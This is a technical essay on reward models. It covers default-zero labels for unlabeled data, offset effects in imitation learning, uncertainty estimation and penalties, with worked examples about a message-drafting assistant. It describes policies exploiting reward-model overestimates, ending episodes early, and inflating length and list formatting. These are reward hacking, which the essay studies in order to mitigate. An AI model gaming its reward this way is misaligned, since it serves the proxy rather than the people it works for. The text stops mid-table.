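Another weakness of a default-zero reward is that its effect depends on where zero happens to lie on the reward scale. Suppose a robot can take a path with ten steps, each with a reward of −1, and a bonus of 5 at the end, for a total of −10 + 5 = −5. Another path has no labels, so it gets 0 and the robot chooses it. If we add 1 to the reward of every labeled step, the labeled path's total becomes 0 + 5 = 5, and the robot chooses that path instead.

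| Added to each labeled step | Labeled path | Unlabeled path | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | Unlabeled |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Labeled |

Preference data cannot show which row is right. If raters compared labeled segments of equal length, the added constant raises both segments' total rewards by the same amount and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. All three versions therefore predict the same choices, but they lead the robot to take different paths.

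The same thing happens with single answers, because comparisons leave the zero point undefined for each prompt. In an earlier example, two meeting announcements scored 1.2 and 1.3, and two condolence notes scored −2 and −3. If unlabeled answers get 0, an unlabeled announcement ranks below both labeled ones, while an unlabeled condolence note ranks above both. Best-of-N selection would then favor labeled announcements and unlabeled condolence notes, although no rater expressed either preference.

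A version of this problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward for moves that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that common versions of the method implicitly give zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Whether the policy gets more total reward by ending the episode then depends on the sign of the other rewards.

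If D is the discriminator's estimate that a move came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Ending the episode forfeits further reward, so the policy can collect more by delaying. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last, and almost nothing for a step back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never takes. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's path earns 0.77, while a path that steps back once before heading to the goal earns 1.06.

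Another common reward, log D, is never positive, so every further step lowers the total. The policy can therefore get a higher total by ending the episode early, for instance by letting a robot fall over.

The offset alone can produce results that look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, so every move earned the same positive reward. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed a policy that directly copied expert demonstrations. A constant positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright, which is most of the problem in this task.

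The same positive form of reward failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding a state that marks the end of an episode and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it too. The arm then quickly learned to imitate people. This works because the demonstrations show when the expert ends an episode, but developers have no comparable evidence about an outcome that is missing from their data.

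### Zero labels that worked

Despite these problems, zero labels have worked well in some experiments. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied policies that learn from a fixed log of past behavior without trying anything new. Only a small part of the log had rewards, so they gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero and trained on the whole log.

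However, they gave unlabeled steps the lowest reward available. In most of their tasks this was 0, with 1 for success. In a walking task with continuous rewards, it was the lowest reward in the labeled data. This treated unlabeled steps as bad rather than neutral, much as some recommender systems treat missing feedback as dislike.

The lowest reward also avoids the offset problem in the path example. The lowest reward for a step there is −1, so an unlabeled path of ten steps gets −10 and loses to the labeled path's −5. If 1 is added to every reward, the lowest reward becomes 0, and the totals become 0 and 5. The labeled path wins by 5 points in both cases. (The two paths must have the same number of steps, or the constant would still matter.)

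In the table below, "labeled only" discards the unlabeled data, "learned reward" predicts the missing rewards with a model trained on the labeled data, and "true rewards" shows the results with complete labels. The Hopper and single-goal maze experiments combined about 10,000 labeled expert steps with a million unlabeled ones. Higher numbers are better, and the last two rows are average success rates in percent.

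| Task and unlabeled data | Labeled only | Learned reward | Zero labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behavior | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behavior | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze, other destinations | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Large maze, other destinations | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Robot arm, four door and drawer tasks | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
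| Robot arm with camera, ten tasks | 60.8 | not tested | 67.3 | 66.4 |

Labeling the data with zero reward did better than discarding it in five of the six rows and always did better than using a learned reward. Yu and colleagues attribute the second result to the learned reward being too high for some steps, which training then steers the policy toward. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so it can't cause this problem. Having too few labels also hurt the learned reward. With mediocre Hopper data, doubling the expert labels to 20,000 steps raised its result from 51.7 to 96.7, close to the 99.2 achieved with zero rewards and the same expert labels.

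### What the wrong labels cost

Yu and colleagues describe the cost and benefit of zero labels in a bound:

learned policy's performance ≥ logged behavior's performance + improvement from training − reward bias − sampling error

More unlabeled data reduces the sampling error, because the algorithm has more examples of what each action leads to. It can also increase the reward bias, because more of the rewards are wrong. In the paper's bound, sampling error grows with the square of the task's effective length, while reward bias grows only in proportion to it, so unlabeled data is most likely to help in long tasks with few labels.

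The bias does no harm if labels are missing completely at random. If 1% of every kind of step has a label, a true reward of 1 averages 0.01 over the whole log and a true reward of 0.5 averages 0.005, so the better step still has the higher average. But if the log contains many drafts that disclose a diagnosis and none has a label, their average is zero whether people would like or dislike them.

The largest gains in the table are probably due largely to the zeros being correct. In the mazes, the unlabeled runs headed for other destinations, so few of them would have earned a reward. Yu and colleagues checked this in multi-goal versions of the mazes, where only 1.6% to 4.3% of the data borrowed from other tasks succeeded at the new one. Scores there also rose much less, from 21.6% to 26.5% in the medium maze and from 13.3% to 14.2% in the large one.

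In the four door and drawer tasks, by contrast, about 60% of the borrowed data on average succeeded at the new task, so most of the zeros there were wrong. The share varied widely between tasks. Doors and drawers start closed in the other tasks, so nearly all the borrowed data counts as success at closing them, including 99.2% for closing the door. Zero labels led to a success rate of 12.3% on that task, while a learned reward led to 99.3%.

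Other failures had different causes. When the labeled Hopper data was mediocre and the unlabeled data random, zero labels scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for the labeled data alone. True rewards scored 38.9, so the zero labels caused most of the drop. When the labeled data was expert and the unlabeled data mediocre, zero labels also did worse than the labeled data alone, but true rewards did no better (64.6), so the added behavior itself caused the drop. The same seems true of three walking tasks, where zero labels averaged 797, true rewards 781 and the labeled data alone 927.

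The amount of unlabeled data also mattered. Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 labeled steps of random behavior with different amounts of unlabeled expert behavior. With 10,000 expert steps, training with zero as the reward for each unlabeled step gave a score of 10.0, compared with 71.9 when training used the true rewards. With a million expert steps, the scores were 97.0 and 102.8.

Yu and colleagues reduced the bias by giving more weight to unlabeled steps for which the algorithm already predicted good results. This raised the average on the door and drawer tasks from 56.4% to 71.2%, and the Hopper score with mediocre unlabeled data from 64.4 to 78.3. Later work has moved away from a fixed reward of zero. For example, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) analyzes a method that labels each step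 with a learned reward minus a penalty for uncertainty.

### How much of the success belongs to the zero

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the labels were not the main reason for the success. They filtered the borrowed door and drawer data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded at the new task, and labeled all of it zero. The resulting policies succeeded 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4% of the time, respectively. The policies did better when more of the labels were wrong, presumably because the data contained more behavior worth copying.

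A policy can learn from such behavior without useful rewards because offline algorithms are conservative. They cannot test unfamiliar actions, so they favor actions whose consequences appear in the log. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues examined how well this conservatism works without a correct reward by training about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Some policies trained on the true rewards, and others on zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed.

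On the Hopper task, policies trained with wrong rewards often did much better than the logged behavior, and some did better than policies trained with the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's tendency to avoid situations that the log does not cover, which they call a survival instinct, combined with a log that happens to favor good behavior. A Hopper's run ends when it falls, so long runs in the log are mostly good ones. A policy trained to stay within familiar situations for as long as possible will therefore tend to avoid falling. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently conservative algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data is biased in a helpful direction.

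The effect disappears when the data lacks such a bias. All the runs of another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, have the same length, and in most cases policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than the logged behavior. Wrong rewards also generally did worse than true ones on more varied Hopper and Walker data, where a policy can stay within familiar situations in many ways, including bad ones. Adding diverse data can therefore make a correct reward more important. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behavior.

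It is unclear how much of this applies to Yu and colleagues' results. They used CQL, an algorithm that Li and colleagues found less robust to wrong rewards than the methods proven to be pessimistic. They also trained their policies with some correct labels, which Li and colleagues' wrong-reward policies did not have. Taking the two studies together, I think the zero labels helped by avoiding overestimates and by being correct for most of the maze data, while conservatism and good logged behavior probably explain much of the remaining success. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones. Putting random labels on Yu and colleagues' unlabeled data would be a direct way to separate the effect of the zeros from that of conservatism and good logged behavior.

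A chatbot company should not expect the same protection. In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates new answers during training and each one is scored, so it can find and exploit a badly chosen zero. Even a conservative offline algorithm avoids only answers that are absent from the log. If the log contains many unlabeled drafts that mention a colleague's illness, the algorithm will treat such drafts as familiar, even though nobody has approved them.

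### A zero that raters define

Developers can give zero a meaning by asking raters a different question. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting the rater reject every answer on the screen. They treat rejection as an extra option with a reward of 0. With two answers A and B, the probability that the rater picks A is

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

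where the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting both. If A scores 1 and B scores −1, the rater picks A 67% of the time, B 9% of the time and neither 24% of the time.

An answer's reward is now the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks it over rejection. An answer with a score of 0 is barely acceptable, because a rater who saw it alone would be as likely to reject it as to accept it. Adding 5 to every score would change the predicted rate of rejection, so the data determine the zero point. The standard for acceptance may still differ between prompts. Raters may reject a factual answer for an error they would forgive in a poem, so a score of 1 means "comfortably acceptable for this request", not a fixed level of quality.

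The accuracy of the zero point depends on how accurately the data reflect the rate of rejections. Suppose raters reject both answers half the time and pick each answer a quarter of the time, and a developer resamples the data so that all three choices are equally common. Under Rho and Lee's formula, this raises every answer's score by 0.69. An answer that raters reject twice as often as they pick it would then score 0 and look barely acceptable. Discarding the rejections removes the zero point. Rho and Lee note that the makers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let raters choose "neither response is valid" but excluded those cases from training.

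Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small scale. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added noise served as the rater, rejecting both continuations when neither was positive enough. They then counted false acceptances, which are selected continuations that the reward model scored above zero but the rater did not accept. With ordinary best-of-N selection, these rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32 candidates. The average quality of the selected continuations also rose, but a larger pool gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one.

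A well-defined zero did not solve this problem by itself. The system generated 16 candidates, stopped if the best one scored above 0, and otherwise generated 16 more. This reduced the time per request from 8.0 seconds to 6.2, but the system made 225 false acceptances and was no more reliable.

Rho and Lee therefore also tried a threshold that rises with the number of candidates. They collected scores for prompts on which the model rarely wrote anything acceptable, and chose the threshold so that the best of N answers would exceed it no more often than a single answer would exceed zero. If 95% of single answers to these prompts score below zero, the threshold for 16 candidates is the score at the 99.7th percentile. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 candidates and 0.75 for 32.

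| | Best of 32 | Two rounds of 16 with a rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 |
| Share of accepted answers that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable answers that the system accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The stricter rule removed 70% of the false acceptances but also rejected about a third of the acceptable answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a refusal is. Human raters may also be less consistent about what they reject than a sentiment classifier is.

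The outside option makes it easier to choose a default score for unlabeled drafts, but it doesn't show what people think of the draft about Dana. If raters never saw a draft that disclosed a private detail, the reward model still has to extrapolate, and it may score the draft well above zero. If the company instead gives unlabeled drafts a 0, the same score as sending no message, they rank below every draft that the model scores as acceptable. When no labeled draft is acceptable, an unlabeled draft ties with sending nothing, and a default slightly below zero would break the tie in favor of sending nothing. To apply such a rule, the company first needs a way to detect that a draft is unlike anything its raters judged.

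## Measuring what a reward model does not know

Training several reward models on the same judgments can help developers distinguish an even split of votes from a missing comparison. If five models all predict a 50% chance that a rater prefers draft A, their predictions consistently indicate an even split. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the training data do not determine the probability.

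*RewardUQ* gives a standard formula for splitting the variance of a rater's choice into two parts:

total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is each model's predicted probability. The variance of p measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty.

| Five predictions | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from every model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
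| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Total uncertainty is the same in both cases, so a developer who wants to find missing preferences needs to measure the epistemic part. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they produce the set of plausible models, and some do not measure epistemic uncertainty.

### A linear head with a variance formula

Most of a reward model is a language model that turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A final layer, the head, turns the embedding into a score. In a Bayesian linear head, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and each weight has a normal prior. The standard deviation of an answer's score is

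u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = λI + sum over training pairs of p(1 − p)(z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ

where z₊ and z₋ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix and λ is the prior precision. H records how much the compared answers differed in each direction, so u is large when an answer has features that never differed within a pair. The same calculation gave the earlier standard deviations of 0.20 for contractions and 1 for private details.

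*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to reduce the computation each update needs. Each comparison of contractions would then add 1 to the precision instead of 0.25, and the standard deviation for contractions would fall to 0.10. The standard deviation for private details would stay at 1, so the method would still flag the right feature.

The formula gives the uncertainty of one answer's score, but a ranking depends on the difference between two scores. Features that come from the prompt, such as its subject, are nearly the same in both answers and largely cancel in z₊ − z₋. The comparisons therefore provide little information about these features, which can make u large even though they do not affect the ranking. Replacing z with the difference between the two embeddings solves this problem. This change doesn't help if the language model gives discreet and disclosing drafts nearly the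 same embedding, because the formula would then give almost no uncertainty about disclosure.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task, and the standard deviation of their scores is the uncertainty estimate. The kind that takes the least compute consists of several small heads trained on one frozen language model. Giving each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights throughout the language model, takes more compute but lets members also learn different embeddings.

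The heads of an ensemble will disagree where there are no labels only if something in training keeps them different. *RewardUQ* starts each head from different random weights and penalizes it for moving away from them. In the weighted sum, no comparison changes the weight on private details, so each head keeps its random starting weight and the heads disagree about disclosure. If the penalty instead pulled every weight toward zero, all the heads would give private details a weight of zero and agree perfectly about disclosure.

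Dropout uses a single model. It sets a random part of the embedding to zero, scores the answer, and repeats this with other random choices. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on the parts removed. Researchers usually treat this spread as epistemic uncertainty, but in the weighted sum it would not reveal missing preference data, because removing a feature with a weight of zero doesn't change the score, however few labels support that weight.

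Ordinary ensemble disagreement can also mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, according to *UBP2* (2026), a paper on learning control tasks from preferences. Its reward model therefore uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the entropy of the members' pooled prediction with the average entropy of their separate predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between value estimates and aleatoric uncertainty from repeated annotations of the same item. Repeated annotations cannot provide an aleatoric estimate for an item that nobody has annotated.

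### Constants that look like disagreement

Comparisons don't define a zero point for the scores on each prompt, so each member of an ensemble can learn a different one. Suppose three members score the two drafts about the moved meeting.

| | Discreet draft | Disclosing draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | −3.8 | −3.7 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 |

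The members agree exactly on how the drafts compare, but the standard deviation of each score suggests enormous uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constants also make the ensemble's median and minimum meaningless. They add a small penalty on (r₊ + r₋)² to the training loss, where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This centers each pair's scores near zero, so every member would score these drafts at about −0.05 and 0.05. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

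The penalty acts only on training pairs, so the constants may drift apart again on unfamiliar prompts. A developer comparing two answers to the same prompt can avoid this problem by calculating the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards, in which the constants cancel.

### Reward models that output a variance

Some reward models output a variance directly. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains one such model, URM, on HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates answers for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. URM outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and the sum of the variances is its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the largest difference between the scores of three trained URMs.

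The meaning of the variance depends on the training loss. Under maximum likelihood, a larger variance fits better where ratings are hard to predict. Lou and colleagues also trained a version that draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the random draws, this loss equals

(mean − rating)² + variance

The training loss is lowest when the predicted variance is zero, however much the ratings vary. Yet the version trained with this loss, built on the stronger of two base models, scored 92.9 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, compared with 91.7 for maximum likelihood. A high ranking score is therefore no evidence that the predicted variance is accurate.

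*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2025) describes PURM, which learns a mean and variance for each answer's reward from comparisons alone. PURM averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both answers' reward distributions, and a larger variance pulls the result toward 50%. Training therefore lowers the variance when the model ranks a pair correctly and raises it when the ranking is wrong.

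Neither kind of training includes a term for answers without labels, so training doesn't raise the variance of those answers. The network calculates their variance from features they share with labeled answers. If URM's raters scored ordinary workplace drafts consistently, the model might well give the draft about Dana's chemotherapy a low variance too, because it is an ordinary workplace draft in most respects. Anchor labels such as "acceptable" and "good" don't solve this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two such labels determine the variance, but only for answers within the range that the data cover.

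In PURM, Sun and colleagues measure an answer's uncertainty by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other answers, rather than by the variance itself. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is exp(−gap²/8), which is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are 4 apart. An answer with a middling score overlaps with many others, so it can look uncertain even if hundreds of raters have judged it.

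### Distance from familiar answers

A developer can also measure how far an answer is from a set of reference answers. The Mahalanobis distance is

√((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) advises reading such distances as signs of unfamiliarity, not as measures of confidence in a response. They do not measure aleatoric uncertainty, and they are only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

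Text that resembles the training data may still have features that nobody has judged. Suppose many training pairs contain two drafts that both disclose a diagnosis. A new draft that discloses one is then close to the training data, although no comparison shows whether disclosure is good or bad. The Bayesian linear head would assign high uncertainty to a comparison between this draft and one that withholds the diagnosis, because its uncertainty depends on the differences within training pairs.

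Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far an answer is from the starting model's answers in an embedding trained to keep information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model, as identified by GPT-4, were consistently far away. If embeddings follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers flag an answer when an ordinary one would be at least that far away less than, say, 1% of the time.

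This method is less suited to finding missing preferences. It measures distance from what the starting model writes, so if that model often discloses diagnoses, drafts that do so count as normal. Training also doesn't push the embedding to keep features that don't help predict the labels. In the company's data, neither contractions nor private details help predict them, so the embedding may discard both. If it does, it can't be used to distinguish indifference from missing data.

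### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four of these methods: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout in a DPO-trained model, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested adapter ensembles and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The training data came from UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and the final tests used RewardBench.

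The researchers counted a prediction as confident if the two answers' reward intervals did not overlap. Their main score was

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions among them. A model with 80 right predictions, 40 of them confident, and 20 wrong ones, 2 of them confident, would score 0.42.

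The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered most. Methods that relied on frozen embeddings benefited greatly from the Skywork models, but with general-purpose Qwen 3 models they did worse than adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

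*RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, so its results do not show which uncertainty estimates would stay reliable when a policy is optimized against them. Its score also cannot separate known ties from unlabeled features. For example, the plausible reward gap between two drafts is about −0.4 to 0.4 if they differ by one contraction, and −2 to 2 if they differ by one private detail. The drafts' reward intervals would overlap in both cases, so the score would count both predictions as unconfident. RewardBench names a better answer in every pair, so a model gets no credit for correctly recognizing a tie.

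### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals a gap in the data only if they extrapolate differently. Suppose the company's raters compared drafts of 50 to 150 words and preferred longer ones because they were more complete. Five reward models learn to add 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 points per 100 words. The policy then writes a 900-word draft about the moved meeting, which colleagues would probably hate. The members score it 3.84 to 4.16 points higher than a 100-word draft, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. The Bayesian linear head would have the same problem, because it also extrapolates linearly from the value of length.

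Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement among an ensemble's members was a weak guide to its error. They trained ensembles to judge summaries of Reddit posts, with labels from one reward model, trained on all the human data, in place of human raters. They therefore knew the exact probability behind each label and could separate label noise from the ensemble's error. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

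Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by pretraining five language models with different random seeds and training five reward models from each. In the summarization and chatbot tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. But even the members of these more varied ensembles shared some errors. When the researchers trained a chatbot on an ensemble's average score, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. The ensemble rewarded lists, as did three of its members when used separately. The human data gave no sign that people wanted more lists, since about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used them. In the summarization task, output length doubled, although raters had preferred only slightly longer summaries.

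Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how disagreement relates to shared error. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and their constants for each prompt are equal. Then

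variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two quantities always add up to σ². With four judges and σ² = 1, they are:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, their average gets worse while the judges appear to agree more. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

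They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The five scores for the 900-word draft are therefore equally consistent with colleagues who love long messages and colleagues who hate them. This undermines methods such as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting*, which assumes that measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be.

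Ensembles can still be useful. On school mathematics problems, the selected answers were correct 2.8 percentage points more often with five judges than with one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not generalize. Measuring shared error on open-ended prompts is difficult because it requires a reliable outside standard. Two separate reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as standards had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

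### A test with known ties and hidden gaps

To test whether an estimator separates indifference from missing preferences, researchers need to know where each occurs. They could use a simulated rater with a known reward and features that they can add to any draft. Some features would affect the rater's choices and others would not. Some would differ between the two drafts in a training pair, while others would always have the same value in both.

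| Effect on the simulated rater | Varies within training pairs? | What a good estimator should report |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | A tie, with low epistemic uncertainty |
| None | No | High epistemic uncertainty |
| Strong | No | High epistemic uncertainty |
| Strong | Yes | A clear preference, with low epistemic uncertainty |

If a feature never varies in the comparison data, the data cannot show whether it matters. An estimator should therefore give high uncertainty about the feature's effect until researchers add labeled comparisons in which it varies. The uncertainty should then fall whether or not the feature matters, but the predicted preference should move away from a tie only if it does.

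The main measure would be how often the estimator gives higher epistemic uncertainty to a pair that differs in a hidden but important feature than to a pair that differs in a known irrelevant one. Random guessing would score 50%. The hidden features should appear often in training, always in both drafts of a pair, so that an estimator cannot succeed just by detecting unusual text. Researchers should also swap the features' roles between runs, in case some are easier to detect than others.

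Simple calculations show what to expect for the company's weighted sum. The ensembles here train on resampled data and start from random weights with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Uncertainty about one more contraction (known tie) | Uncertainty about one more private detail (never varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | 0.20 | 1 |
| Ensemble kept near its random starting weights | about 0.2 | about 1 |
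| Ensemble with weights pulled to zero | about 0.2 | 0 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0 |

Pulling the weights toward zero makes the ensemble's uncertainty higher for the tie than for the missing preference. Neural networks may behave differently, so the test is worth running on them.

Existing experiments cover parts of this problem. Gleave and Irving knew the exact label noise but did not withhold any particular feature. Sun and colleagues tested PURM separately on inconsistent labels and unfamiliar data. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty measure rose until about half were reversed, then fell. The measure was also higher on five unfamiliar datasets of mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text (0.046 to 0.065) than on ordinary chat (0.031). Because it rose in both tests, one cannot tell from a high value whether the labels were inconsistent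 or missing.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar withheld whole kinds of judgment, such as the helpfulness of replies to provocative requests, but measured accuracy rather than uncertainty. Researchers could build most of the test without collecting many new labels by applying the four methods from *RewardUQ* to the same data and adding pairs that raters had judged equally good.

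## Penalizing outcomes the reward model is unsure about

A developer who has an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can subtract it from the reward model's score:

penalized score = r − λu

Here r is the estimated reward, u is the uncertainty about it, usually a standard deviation, and λ is the price of one unit of uncertainty. (This λ is separate from the one that sets the price of the KL penalty.)

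Unlike a default of zero, this rule treats indifference and missing preferences differently. In the message-drafting example, the weights on contractions and private details were both zero, but their standard deviations were 0.2 and 1. If λ is 1, each contraction lowers a draft's score by 0.2 points and each private detail lowers it by 1 point, so the policy has a much stronger incentive to leave out private details.

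New labels also change the penalty. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of drafts that differ by one private detail. If they choose the disclosing draft nine times, the estimated weight becomes 1.24 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and the penalized value of disclosure rises from −1 to 0.64. If they choose the discreet draft nine times, the penalized value falls to −1.84.

### How large the penalty has to be

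Suppose a familiar answer has r = 1.0 and u = 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has r = 1.8 and u = 0.9. The familiar answer wins if

1.0 − 0.2λ > 1.8 − 0.9λ

which means that λ must exceed 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. But members of an ensemble often share errors. If they wrongly agree about the unfamiliar answer and u comes out as 0.3, λ must exceed 8.

| λ | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer, u = 0.9 | Unfamiliar answer, u = 0.3 |
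|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −0.6 |

In other comparisons, a λ of 8 would make an answer that scored 2 points higher than its rival lose if its uncertainty was more than 0.25 higher. Raising λ is therefore a poor way to correct for a bad estimate of u.

### Whether overestimates justify a penalty

The usual argument for a penalty is that optimizers select overestimates, especially among unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Their reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when one model was used to pick the best of several answers, models built on other pretraining runs scored that answer much lower than the first model did, and the gap persisted in larger models. The models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, particularly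 when the KL penalty was weak.

An overestimated score should be corrected, but the right correction may be smaller than the penalty. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and u is the standard deviation of independent noise in each score. The formula from Gao and colleagues then reduces the familiar answer's score from 1.0 to 0.96 and the unfamiliar answer's from 1.8 to 0.99. A company that cared only about average quality should be nearly indifferent between the two, but a penalty with λ = 2 puts the familiar answer ahead by 0.6.

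Like the choice between the two drafts about Dana, a larger penalty needs a further premise. Either u is too low for unfamiliar answers, or a bad answer would do more harm than a good one would do good. Such harm is much less plausible for a limerick.

The type of uncertainty matters too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* treats uncertainty as evidence that the reward is untrustworthy, and discounts the reward for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But discounting for aleatoric uncertainty would penalize a known tie, such as the raters' even split over contractions. A discount that multiplies the score also raises negative scores, so halving −2 gives −1.

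### What the state of the world reveals

People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, which is another reason to be wary of unfamiliar outcomes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its reward depends only on reaching the door on the far side. But Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

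Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice. For each one, it calculates how likely she would be to leave the room in its present state, adding up the probabilities of all the paths she could have taken to get there. Reward functions that penalize broken vases make an intact vase likely, so the robot infers such a penalty. The robot learns little about carpets, because walking on one leaves no trace. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes this as treating the present state as if people had chosen it.

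Shah and colleagues used small simulated worlds to compare this algorithm with a simple penalty for any change to the features of the starting state.

| Situation | Penalty for any change | Preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|
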